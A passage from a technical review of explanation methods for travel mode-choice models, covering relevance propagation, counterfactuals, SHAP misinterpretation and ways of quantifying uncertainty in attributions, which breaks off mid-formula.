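Layer-wise relevance propagation uses the weights inside a neural network. Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2021), in *Why did you predict that?*, brought it to travel choice from image recognition, where it shows which pixels led a network to see, say, a horse. It starts from the score the network gives one option, before the last step turns the scores into probabilities. Then it works backwards, dividing each node's relevance $R_k$ among the nodes that feed it:

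$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of node $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to node $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a node with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes relevances of 3 and −1 back to them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the option's score. The user sees a table of the inputs, colored red where the relevance is positive and blue where it is negative.

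A logit is a network with no hidden layers, so the rule also applies to the example. The car's score of −2.5 splits into −1.5 for time, −1.5 for cost and +0.5 for the constant. Time now lowers the car's score because the method in effect compares 30 minutes with zero minutes rather than with a typical trip.

Alwosheel and colleagues first tried the method on choices they had simulated from known preferences. When the simulated people disliked an attribute, its value was shown in blue for the chosen option and in red for the other options. When they liked it, the colours were reversed. An attribute with no effect stayed almost white. These results are encouraging but limited, since they show three cases per dataset, all of which the network had predicted correctly.

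They then trained a network with ten hidden nodes on 77,638 London trips by car, public transport or on foot. For one traveller, a middle-aged woman with a driving licence and two cars, the network gave driving a probability of 0.99. The long travel times of the other modes were strongly red. The car's own travel time was strongly blue, although driving was the fastest option. An analyst who knows the method expects this, but a traveller might well conclude that the car was too slow.

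Contrary to expectations, in one uncertain prediction of driving, owning a car did not count in favour of driving and having no licence hardly mattered. Alwosheel and colleagues accept two odd values out of eleven and leave the final decision to the analyst. This makes the heat map a fairly lenient test, because an analyst who already likes the model can excuse any values that do not fit.

They chose relevance propagation because they consider perturbation, known in transport research as sensitivity analysis, the wrong way to explain a prediction. Perturbation means changing an input and watching the output. Their practical objection is that every change requires another run of the network. Their deeper objection is that perturbation finds the inputs that would most change a prediction, which may not be the inputs that produced it. They borrow the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers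 hide part of a rooster. Altering the flower pixels to reveal the rest of the bird might make "rooster" more probable, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the flowers were evidence of a rooster.

The distinction is sound, though computing time hardly matters for a network this small. But Alwosheel and colleagues do not keep to the distinction when they interpret their own heat maps. In one case, public transport's travel time had a negative relevance for public transport, and they conclude that a shorter journey would have made that mode more likely. The heat map for one option is not enough to support this claim about perturbation, because the shorter journey would also change the network's scores for driving and walking. Planners often want to know what would change the prediction.

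Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2019) had earlier used the same London trips to introduce prototypical examples to choice modelling in *‘Computer says no’ is not enough*. A prototype is an invented trip that the network assigns to one mode with near certainty. To create one for driving, for example, the software starts from random input values and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the predicted probability of driving, while keeping the network's weights fixed and the inputs within the range of the data. A prototype describes the model as a whole and does not explain any particular prediction.

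The walking prototypes were trips of about 200 metres, and the driving prototypes had light traffic and high car ownership. A logit fitted to the same data also gave the prototypes high probabilities. But the people in the driving prototypes had no driving licence. Alwosheel and colleagues point out that "driving" in these data includes passengers and taxis. That can't fully explain the result, because the licence had the fourth-largest effect in their logit, in the expected direction. Perhaps the other inputs had already brought the probability so close to 1 that a licence could add almost nothing.

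The driving prototypes cover 13 to 16 kilometres in a straight line in about 15 minutes, which means crossing London at more than 50 kilometres an hour. The average trip in the data is 4.7 kilometres and would take 17 minutes by car. Prototypes can show whether each input raises or lowers the network's predicted probability of a choice, but they do not necessarily resemble real trips.

### Counterfactual explanations

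A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would change the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal as the closest possible world in which the model returns a different result. The software searches for the altered case $x'$ that is nearest to the original $x$:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the prediction for } x' \text{ differs from the one for } x$$

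In the example, lowering the train fare by €1 raises the train's utility to −2.5, the same as the car's, so each has a probability of 0.36. Any larger cut makes the train the most probable choice. The user would see a sentence such as "If the train cost just over €1 less, the model would predict train."

A train that is five minutes faster would also tie with the predicted choice, as would a bus that is €1 cheaper or five minutes faster. These changes are equivalent in the model because its value of time (the money a traveller would give up to save time) is €0.20 a minute, which makes five minutes worth €1. Which change counts as closest therefore depends on the distance measure $d$, which the analyst chooses. The 2017 paper suggests that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one alone. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) adds that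 the basic definition ignores whether a change is plausible or whether anyone could make it. For example, a traveller can't cut a fare, as a planner can, but might be able to catch a faster train.

A counterfactual about the most likely option can also make a small change seem large. Saying that the cheaper ticket changes the prediction from "car" to "train" can suggest that everyone would switch, but among 1,000 travellers like this one, only about 55 more would take the train. Showing the probabilities before and after the change prevents this misreading.

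### Why car, rather than what?

Someone who asks why a model predicted "car" usually has an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" The distinction matters more for choices than for most predictions, because an option's probability depends on the attributes of the other options as well as its own. In a logit model, the difference between the two options' utilities directly answers the second question.

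| Comparison | Constant | Time | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car minus bus | +0.50 | +0.75 | −1.00 | +0.25 |
| Car minus train | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 |

The car leads both the bus and the train by 0.25, but for different reasons. Its biggest advantage over the bus is that it is 15 minutes faster. It is only five minutes faster than the train, and its biggest advantage over the train is the constant, which represents whatever the analyst did not measure about driving. A single list of reasons for "car" would hide this difference.

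Facts about the traveller, such as income, can affect several utilities at once. *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from readable equations, derives the condition under which an input makes an option more likely. Applied to utilities, it is

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x} = P_i\left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} - \sum_r P_r \frac{\partial V_r}{\partial x}\right)$$

An input makes an option more likely only if it raises that option's utility by more than the probability-weighted average increase across all options. Suppose a higher income adds 0.1 to the car's utility, 0.3 to the train's and nothing to the bus's. The car's probability falls from 0.39 to 0.38 even though its utility rises. An explanation of the car's utility alone would wrongly list income as a reason to drive.

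Neural networks have a further problem because, as in a logit, only the differences between their scores affect the probabilities. Suppose two networks always give the same probabilities, but one adds the same income term to all three scores. A heat map of the car's score would show income as relevant in that network and not in the other. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports a simple remedy from image recognition: starting the backward pass from the probabilities instead of the scores. The explanation then covers why one class ranked above the others.

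Noé and colleagues object to the usual practice of computing SHAP separately for each option, because it ignores how the probabilities relate to one another. They instead attribute changes in the ratios between probabilities to individual features. In the example, the shorter time multiplies the ratio of car to bus by 1.65 and the higher cost multiplies it by 0.78. Together they multiply it by 1.28, from 1 to 0.391/0.305. The factors are the same whichever change is applied first. The results are harder to display, however, because each contribution has a direction as well as a size. With three options, a contribution can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, but with six modes it would need five dimensions.

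A common shortcut is to add up the absolute values for all options and show one bar per input. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) advises against this for the type of classifier it studies and keeps a separate value for each pair of input and class. For a mode choice, a single bar would hide whether an input counts for or against the car.

### What mode-choice studies conclude from SHAP

An attribution describes how a model used an input. It is not a causal effect, which is how people's choices would change if someone changed that input. Studies of mode choice nevertheless often use SHAP attributions to support policy advice.

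Weißhaar explained a random forest trained on the London data, using a sample of 250 trips. Car ownership changed the predicted probability of driving by 15 percentage points on average, and gender by only 0.4. Walking time changed it by 4.4 points, so the prediction for driving also depends on an attribute of a competing mode. These results give weak support to Weißhaar's suggestion that raising parking fees and promoting car sharing may be feasible ways to reduce driving. Parking fees were not among the inputs. The cost of driving covered only fuel and the congestion charge, and travel costs were relatively unimportant to the model. The case for car sharing is weak because people who already want to drive are more likely to buy a car.

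Srisurin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study of predicting travel mode choice of school children*, collected 1,498 questionnaires in Sahiwal, Pakistan. From variable importance and SHAP, they conclude that travel cost, household income and distance, among other things, were "significantly influencing" how children travelled to school. But a large SHAP attribution means only that the model relied heavily on an input. It doesn't show that the input influenced the choice, and it comes with no significance test.

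In *School travel mode choice in two medium-sized south Asian cities*, Abdullah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared Sahiwal with Kandy in Sri Lanka. Their SHAP values linked a higher cost for a mode with continued use of it. They take this as a sign that families travel out of necessity and do not switch modes when costs rise. Families who use a mode may equally spend more on it or report its cost differently. A planner who read the SHAP values as causal effects would expect higher bus fares to attract passengers.

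A model can produce plausible attributions but still respond implausibly when its inputs change. The master's thesis *An Explainable AI Approach to Travel Mode Choice Modeling* (2026) trained XGBoost on the London data and found plausible effects with SHAP and three other methods. But when the thesis varied the travel time by car, the same model sometimes responded in ways that made no behavioural sense. This is a good reason to run such scenarios before using a model for policy, even if its SHAP chart looks plausible. The thesis describes its results as predictive associations, not causal effects.

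Balfaqih and Arief are similarly careful in interpreting their results. In their freight data, a destination in Zambia lowered the predicted probability of air transport by 0.27 on average, and one in Nigeria raised it by 0.21. Access to a port did not explain the pattern. They suggest that good road corridors in southern Africa and congested ports elsewhere might explain it, but their data include neither, so they propose adding such variables to future models.

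Researchers outside transport also mistake attributions for facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research that uses SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% of the papers treated the output as evidence of relationships in the data. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* notes that researchers may also give logit coefficients a causal meaning that the estimation does not justify.

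A more modest use of SHAP is to find ideas for improving a logit. In *Teaching freight mode choice models new tricks using interpretable machine learning methods*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used SHAP on shipments to and from the Austin region in Texas to find curved relationships that their first logit had treated as straight lines. Adding these curves made the logit more accurate. If SHAP suggests a curve that isn't there, the analyst may notice the mistake when the revised logit fits no better. Xu and colleagues still hold that machine learning cannot replace choice models in policy work that requires causal mechanisms.

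The word "counterfactual" can cause the same confusion, because researchers also use it for predictions of what people would do. *A deep causal inference model for interpretable travel behaviour analysis* (2024) estimates how Londoners would travel if shops and restaurants were within 7.8 kilometres of where they set out. In its simulation, the share of walking and cycling rises by about 47%. That figure is only as good as the causal assumptions behind it. A counterfactual explanation needs no such assumptions because it describes only the model. For example, it can show with certainty that a train ticket €1 cheaper brings the train level with the car in the model, but not that it would do so for real travellers.

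## How uncertain the explanation itself is

A SHAP chart for the car trip shows +0.50 for time and −0.25 for cost, but not how uncertain either number is. LIME charts have the same problem. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that LIME's ranking of the features depends strongly on random noise and on how many altered copies of the input it makes. Researchers have therefore proposed intervals for attributions. These intervals cover different kinds of error, and an attribution can have a very narrow interval even when the prediction is little better than a guess.

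### Three sources of variation

Explanations are uncertain partly because some methods, such as Kernel SHAP and LIME, use random samples. Two runs on the same model and trip therefore give slightly different numbers. Using more samples reduces this variation, and as a rule, four times as many halve the error.

The reference data are another source of uncertainty. An analyst who compares a trip with 100 randomly chosen trips will get a different answer with another 100. More computation reduces this variation too, until the method uses every trip in the reference group. But someone still has to choose the group, because computation can't determine whether to compare the trip with, for example, all trips in the survey, all train trips or one typical car trip.

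The model's epistemic uncertainty is the third source, because a model fitted to another sample of travellers would give different attributions. An analyst can measure this variation by retraining the model many times, but more computation does not remove it.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate the model's share of the variation from the explainer's. For an attribution $R$ and a fitted model $\theta$,

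$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer}}$$

Suppose a LIME coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.03 across retrained models and 0.04 across repeated runs on one model. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is 0.05. Making 16 times as many altered copies cuts the 0.04 to 0.01, but the total falls only to 0.032. An analyst has to run the explainer several times on each model to separate the two sources of variation. This calculation does not include the choice of reference group, because the analyst makes it beforehand.

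### Standard errors in the three-mode example

For a logit explained on the utility scale against a single reference trip, SHAP needs no random sampling. The attribution of input $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between the actual value $x_i$ and the reference value $r_i$, so its standard error follows directly:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - r_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\phi_i) = |x_i - r_i|\,\mathrm{SE}(\beta_i)$$

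Suppose the standard errors are 0.005 for the time coefficient of −0.05 and 0.05 for the cost coefficient of −0.25. The car trip is 10 minutes shorter and €1 more expensive than the reference trip, so both attributions have a standard error of 0.05. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.40 to 0.60 for time and from about −0.35 to −0.15 for cost.

These intervals cover coefficient error alone. They take for granted that utility is a linear function of time and cost, and that a 40-minute trip is the right comparison. Other reference trips give very different results for time:

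| Reference car trip | Attribution of time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 min | +0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 25 min | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| 0 min | −1.50 | −1.79 to −1.21 |

No two of these intervals overlap, although every row uses the same model, data and trip. Layer-wise relevance propagation in effect makes the comparison in the last row.

The probability scale has no such simple formula, but the analyst can draw many pairs of coefficients from their estimated distribution, repeat the SHAP calculation for each pair and take the middle 95% of the results. If only the time coefficient varies, from −0.06 to −0.04, time's contribution to the probability of driving falls from about 14 to 9 percentage points.

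If the analyst surveyed a million more people and found the same coefficients, both intervals on the utility scale would shrink almost to points, but the probability of driving would still be 0.39. A user who sees that both intervals exclude zero might wrongly conclude that "car" is a safe prediction.

### Intervals over sampled references

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that a SHAP attribution against a group of references is the average of the attributions against each member, for versions of SHAP that draw missing inputs from a fixed reference distribution. Analysts can therefore use the ordinary standard error of a mean. If the attributions against $N$ sampled references have the mean $\bar\phi$ and the standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

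$$\bar\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If the software also samples the order in which the inputs change, it can draw a new random order with each reference, so the same formula covers both kinds of sampling error.

Merrick and Taly applied this to a model of hourly bike rentals that predicted 210 rentals for one hour. Against 100 randomly chosen hours, the time of day had an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The official Kernel SHAP software issues a warning if a user asks for more than 100 references, so many published charts probably rely on samples as small as 100.

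The time of day had the largest attribution of the five inputs in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but the positive and negative values largely cancelled out. The narrower interval therefore makes this input seem unimportant. The same can happen with the car trip. If half of 1,000 reference trips took 40 minutes and half took 20, travel time would contribute +0.50 in half the comparisons and −0.50 in the other half. The mean would be zero, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. Merrick and Taly advise users to look at the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean, and also try grouping references that give similar attributions.

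Merrick and Taly's loan example shows how much the choice of reference group matters. A model scored one applicant's risk of default at 0.28, high enough for a rejection. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.00 to that score when the applicant was compared with all applicants, and 0.03 when compared only with accepted ones. None of the intervals was wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Each reference group corresponds to a different question, and Merrick and Taly recommend settling the question first and then choosing references to match. A planner who wants to know why the model predicts car for this traveller but train for others should use those other travellers as references.

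Versions of SHAP also differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Merrick and Taly use a toy model that recommends hiring every man and no woman for a removals firm. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. The original definition of SHAP fills in a missing input with values typical given the known ones. For a man who lifts well, it assigns 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting. Kernel SHAP doesn't account for the correlation between sex and lifting, and assigns 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting. With enough samples, both results would have very narrow intervals, although only the second matches what the model uses.

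All these intervals are for the average attribution over a chosen reference group, with the model held constant. A user would be wrong to read a narrow interval as confidence in the prediction, because even a badly fitted model gets narrow intervals with enough references.

### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put a probability distribution over LIME's coefficients. They assume that the model's output $y$ for an altered case $z$ is a linear function plus an error:

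$$y = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for cases closer to the original case $x$, so the fit has to be tighter there. The resulting distribution over the coefficients $\phi$ has a closed form, and its mean is the ordinary LIME answer. The same calculation gives intervals for SHAP if Kernel SHAP's weights replace LIME's. Slack and colleagues call the two methods BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

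The interval estimates where the coefficient would settle if the software tried unlimited altered cases. Slack and colleagues tested this by computing 95% intervals from 100 altered cases and checking whether they contained the values computed from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and several kinds of image, BayesLIME's intervals contained those values 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%.

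The framework also estimates how many more altered cases the software needs to produce an interval of a given width. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the width. A fixed default, such as 1,000 altered cases for every explanation, is therefore wasteful for some explanations and far too small for others.

As the number of altered cases grows, the interval narrows towards zero width, but any mismatch between LIME's straight line and the model's behaviour remains. Slack and colleagues report that mismatch separately, in the error term. In the running example, suppose LIME varies only the car's travel time, evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, and weights all the altered trips equally. The coefficient would settle at about −0.011 per minute, although the true slope at 30 minutes is −0.012. The gap is small because a logit's probabilities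 change smoothly. It could be much larger for a model made of decision trees, whose output jumps at thresholds.

Slack and colleagues describe their output as a 95% chance that a feature's importance lies within a given range. Running the software longer can narrow this interval without revealing anything more about travellers. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* objects that such intervals assume one fixed model and training set, while many models may perform equally well on the same data. A traveller who sees "95%" next to "car" could also easily take it as the chance of driving.

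### Choosing which altered cases to try

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep Slack and colleagues' linear model but choose the altered cases more carefully. Their method, EAGLE, starts with 10 random cases. It then generates 1,000 candidates, runs the model on the 10 with the highest values of

$$\pi_x(z)\; z^\top V z,$$

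refits the linear model and repeats the cycle until it has run the model 500 times. The matrix $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients, so $z^\top V z$ is large for a case that would reduce it a great deal. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ keeps the search near the original case. BayesLIME has a similar selection rule, but it ignores how close a candidate is.

On six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 model runs to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500, or 22% to 38% fewer. This measure of uncertainty depends only on which cases the method tried, not on the model's outputs, so it can't show that the explanation fits the model better.

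Chugh and colleagues also explained the same cases repeatedly and measured how far the top five features overlapped from run to run, where 1 means a perfect match. On four tabular datasets, EAGLE scored 0.78 to 0.82 and plain LIME scored 0.65 to 0.77. BayesLIME scored 0.62 to 0.77, no better than plain LIME. Slack and colleagues had reported that their methods were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, but they measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Chugh and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to an analyst who wants the same top five features on every run.

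The comparison gives every method the same number of model runs, which favours methods that choose carefully which altered cases to run. On one dataset of criminal records, 500 runs took EAGLE 8.2 seconds per explanation, BayesLIME 14.6 seconds and plain LIME 0.11 seconds. If LIME's running time grows in proportion to the number of runs, it could do about 40,000 runs in the time EAGLE takes for 500. EAGLE therefore makes sense when each model run is slow or costs money. Most mode-choice models run almost instantly, so it is probably better to use plain LIME with many more runs and estimate the uncertainty of the result with BayesLIME's formula.

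EAGLE's intervals, like BayesLIME's, are for the coefficients of a local linear model. They narrow fastest when the software selects informative inputs to run through the choice model, regardless of how predictable the traveller is.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain explanations

The analyst has to explain more than one version of a model to cover uncertainty about it. Bykov, Müller and colleagues did this for layer-wise relevance propagation in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020). They drew 100 sets of weights by leaving dropout on, computed a heat map for each set, and took percentiles of each input's relevance across the heat maps. If the 5th percentile is positive, the input had positive relevance in at least 95% of the heat maps.

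In one example, a network labelled a photograph "castle", and the ordinary heat map gave positive relevance to a lamppost as well as to the castle. The lamppost's relevance was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, while the castle's was positive at both. For a mode-choice network, the same procedure could show that the car's travel time counts against driving in nearly every version of the network, while the relevance of income changes sign between versions.

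The interval describes how relevance varies across plausible weights, as far as dropout represents them. The map of 5th percentiles doesn't explain any one network, and its values generally don't add up to the option's score. The easiest mistake is to read "positive in 95% of the heat maps" as a 95% chance that the predicted option is right.

Chen and colleagues generalise the idea to any explainer and any way of sampling models. They call the resulting collection of attributions the explanation distribution and summarise it by its mean, spread or percentiles, or by listing the inputs whose relevance exceeds a threshold in a required share of the models. They also prove a limit on the error. For the average of one attribution that can vary over a range $D$, computed from $S$ sampled models, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

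$$W_1 + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

The square-root term shrinks as the analyst samples more models. With $D = 1$ and 95% probability, it is 0.30 for 20 models and 0.03 for 2,000. The term $W_1$ is the distance between the explanations under the exact Bayesian posterior and under the approximation the analyst used, such as dropout. Sampling more models does not change $W_1$, and it is hard to estimate because the exact posterior usually can't be computed.

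Chen and colleagues tested their framework on simulated faults in electrical signals, whose locations they knew exactly. They explained each classification by masking parts of the signal and recording how the probability changed. On the seven hardest types of fault, averaging the explanations of five networks raised the overlap with the true fault from 0.26 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the overlap fell for two of the seven. Averaging over dropout samples didn't improve it. These figures support using an ensemble for the explanation itself, but they don't show whether the intervals are the right width.

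In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the intervals by checking how often the range of four networks' attributions contained the fifth network's. It did so 60.1% of the time, almost exactly the theoretical 60%. In general, the range of $S$ attributions contains the next one with probability $(S-1)/(S+1)$. An analyst who trains a choice model ten times and reports the lowest and highest attributions therefore has an 82% interval, and a 95% interval requires 39 models. These probabilities apply to one more network trained in the same way, so the interval, like the entropy split, does not reflect mistakes that all the networks share.

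With many explainers, explaining an ensemble's average prediction gives a different result from averaging its members' explanations. With SHAP on the probability scale, the two results are the same if all members use the same references, because SHAP is linear in the model's output. A planner who already uses an ensemble's average probabilities can therefore explain them with the members' average SHAP values and show the range of those values across members.

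### Sets that contain the best model's explanation

In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) address the problem that two nearly optimal models can have vastly different explanations. In both frequentist and Bayesian settings, they construct a set of explanations that contains the best model's explanation with high probability, even though the best model is unknown.

For the example logit, the analyst can do a simple version of this by computing the attributions for every pair of time and cost coefficients that is jointly plausible at the 95% level. This set extends 2.45 standard errors to each side of the estimates, so time ranges from 0.38 to 0.62 and cost from −0.37 to −0.13. Separate intervals would extend only 1.96 standard errors, but the joint set has to be wider because it must contain both true values at once.

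The joint set also shows which combinations of time and cost attributions are plausible, which separate bars on a chart do not. When a survey's faster options are also more expensive, the errors in the time and cost coefficients are often correlated. The most extreme time attribution may then be plausible only with a narrow range of cost attributions.

The stated probability is how likely the set is to contain the best model's explanation. The best model may still give the car a probability of only 0.39. "Best" here means best among the kinds of model the analyst considered.

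### Adding imaginary travellers to a decision tree

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid retraining. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves, and its prediction is the share of the leaf's training cases that belong to the class in question. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ travellers in a leaf drove. If $m$ more travellers arrive whose choices nobody recorded, the share of drivers could be anywhere in the interval

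$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\; \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

If 4 of 10 travellers drive, the estimated probability of driving is 0.40. Adding two travellers who may or may not drive turns that estimate into an interval from 0.33 to 0.50. If 400 of 1,000 travellers drive, adding two gives an interval from 0.399 to 0.401.

For a tree with a fixed structure, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities. The user chooses a total number $s$ of extra cases, and the software assigns them one at a time to whichever leaf would move the SHAP value furthest, first downward to find the lower end of the interval and then upward to find the upper end. A milder version averages over random assignments. For a random forest, the software may combine leaves that no real case could reach together, so the worst-case interval can be wider than necessary.

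In one example, a tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. With $s = 2$, the worst-case intervals for the size of the contribution were 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. These intervals are enough to identify glucose and body mass index as the two main factors, but not to establish which mattered more. The order could still be certain even though the intervals overlap, because the extreme values may require different assignments of the extra cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference between the two attributions instead.

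They compared the method with 100 retrainings on resampled data. For each case, they checked whether the features with the longest intervals were also those whose SHAP values varied most between retrainings. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 across four datasets for random forests, and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The method can therefore find the least stable attributions in a forest with little computation. The correlation doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough, because it would be the same if every interval were ten times shorter. Features that a forest barely uses will also have short intervals and vary little between retrainings, which probably accounts for part of the agreement.

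Each interval is the range an attribution could take if $s$ unlabelled cases joined the training data and the splits stayed the same. It is not a 95% interval, and $s$ is not a confidence level. Users are especially likely to mistake a short interval for confidence in the prediction, because the two often occur together. In the random forests, less decisive predictions tended to have longer intervals, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.74. But the leaf with 400 drivers among 1,000 travellers is a counterexample, because a few extra cases would barely change its probability, while any one traveller's choice remains very uncertain.

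### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, which Helena Löfström and colleagues published in 2024, derives the attribution's interval from an interval for the predicted probability. It applies Venn-Abers calibration, which corrects a model's probabilities using cases outside its training data. The software corrects the probability twice, once as if the new case belonged to the class and once as if it did not, which gives a lower and an upper probability. A feature's weight is the difference between the calibrated probability for the case and the average calibrated probability after changing that feature. The bounds on the probabilities give bounds on the weight. Chugh and colleagues treat this as a separate line of work from the Bayesian methods. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) offers a quicker version.

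Here a wide interval implies that the calibration data leave the predicted probability poorly determined. But the outcome can be uncertain even when the interval is narrow. An interval of 0.38 to 0.40 for the probability of driving would still mean that about six in ten such travellers don't drive.

### Intervals for average importance

Planners more often see a chart of average importance than an explanation of one trip. The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, such as the 15 percentage points that Weißhaar found for car ownership in London. An interval based on the spread of the values across the sampled trips would leave out the error in the fitted model. That error does not average out when the software discards the signs. For example, if an input has no effect but the fitted model, by chance, gives it +0.02 for some trips and −0.02 for others, the mean absolute value is 0.02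 however many trips the analyst includes.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) derive valid intervals for this average and for the mean squared SHAP value. They show that plugging a fitted model into the formula works only if the model's error shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size, which is not achievable in practice. Their estimator adds two corrections to the plug-in value, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the model, based on the differences between its predictions and actual outcomes. For the mean absolute value, they also replace the absolute value function with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows, because the usual theory fails at the function's kink at zero.

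The interval is for a variable's importance in the population the data came from, not its importance to one fitted model. It uses the SHAP values of the true average outcome for people with given inputs, which in a mode-choice survey would be the true share of drivers among travellers with the same recorded data. The interval is useful for deciding whether to include car ownership in the next survey. An analyst checking a particular neural network needs that network's own SHAP values, even where they differ from the population's. The interval also doesn't measure uncertainty about an individual traveller's attribution or choice. Car ownership can have a large and precisely estimated average importance while the model gives a particular traveller probabilities of 0.39 for car and 0.305 for each alternative.

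## Explaining the uncertainty and using it to select an explanation

An analyst can also explain the uncertainty. A planner who knows only that a prediction is uncertain can't tell whether this is because the options are evenly matched or because the survey contained few similar trips. More data would help only in the second case. Other researchers use the uncertainty to decide whether to show the user an attribution, a counterfactual or no explanation.

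### CLUE: a nearby trip with a more certain prediction

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) present CLUE, a method that changes the inputs until the uncertainty falls, whereas an ordinary counterfactual changes them until the prediction changes. They argue that an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, and that an explanation of it would reflect the same accidents. They therefore use attributions for confident predictions and CLUE for uncertain ones.

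An unrestricted search could reduce the uncertainty with an impossible trip, such as a bus ride that takes no time. CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on the same kind of data. One network compresses a case into a short list of numbers $z$, and the other turns such a list back into a realistic case $x(z)$. For an original case $x_0$, CLUE looks for

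$$\min_z \; H\big(y \mid x(z)\big) + d\big(x(z), x_0\big)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $d$ is the distance from the original case. The search starts from the compressed version of the original trip. At each step, the software rebuilds a trip from $z$, runs the choice model on it and adjusts $z$ to lower the sum, for at most 35 steps. The user then sees what changed. Small changes in numerical inputs stay hidden unless they move the input by at least 15 percentile points in the training data.

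Suppose most trips in a survey were shorter than 12 kilometres, and a planner wants a prediction for someone who commutes 40. If $H$ is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, CLUE might return a similar commuter who travels 10 kilometres, with travel times and costs adjusted to match. The planner would learn that the trip's length makes the prediction unreliable and that the next survey should include more long trips. If $H$ is the total entropy, the same answer could just mean that travellers' choices are more evenly split between modes over long distances.

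CLUE is less useful for the traveller in the running example, whose uncertainty is almost all aleatoric. Even halving the car's travel time to 15 minutes would lower the entropy only from 1.57 to 1.41 bits. The search would have to change the trip greatly to find a confident prediction. The predicted mode might also change, because in their main experiments Antorán and colleagues gave no weight to keeping the prediction the same.

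To test whether CLUE finds real sources of uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on real data and treated it as the truth. They drew artificial cases from it, trained a Bayesian neural network on those, and checked whether CLUE's changes to the inputs also reduced the uncertainty or error under the "true" model. They scored each method on how large a reduction it achieved relative to the size of its changes. Across five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE came first or joint first in five of ten comparisons. It did best on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, but on law school records, which have four, it did worse than a method that replaces some inputs with their expected values. Many mode-choice models have a handful of inputs, so the simpler method may suit them better. In a small user study, CLUE helped machine learning students predict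 when a model would be uncertain.

CLUE also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. A weak autoencoder reconstructs unusual cases as ordinary ones. For example, it might turn someone who cycles 25 kilometres to work into a typical cyclist. CLUE then presents these errors as if they were reasons for the uncertainty. The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a logit or a neural network, so it wouldn't work on the decision trees that Bohlouli and colleagues used in Italy.

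### Shapley values for entropy and variance

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but apply it to the entropy of the prediction. For a set $S$ of inputs with known values $x_S$, the quantity to divide is

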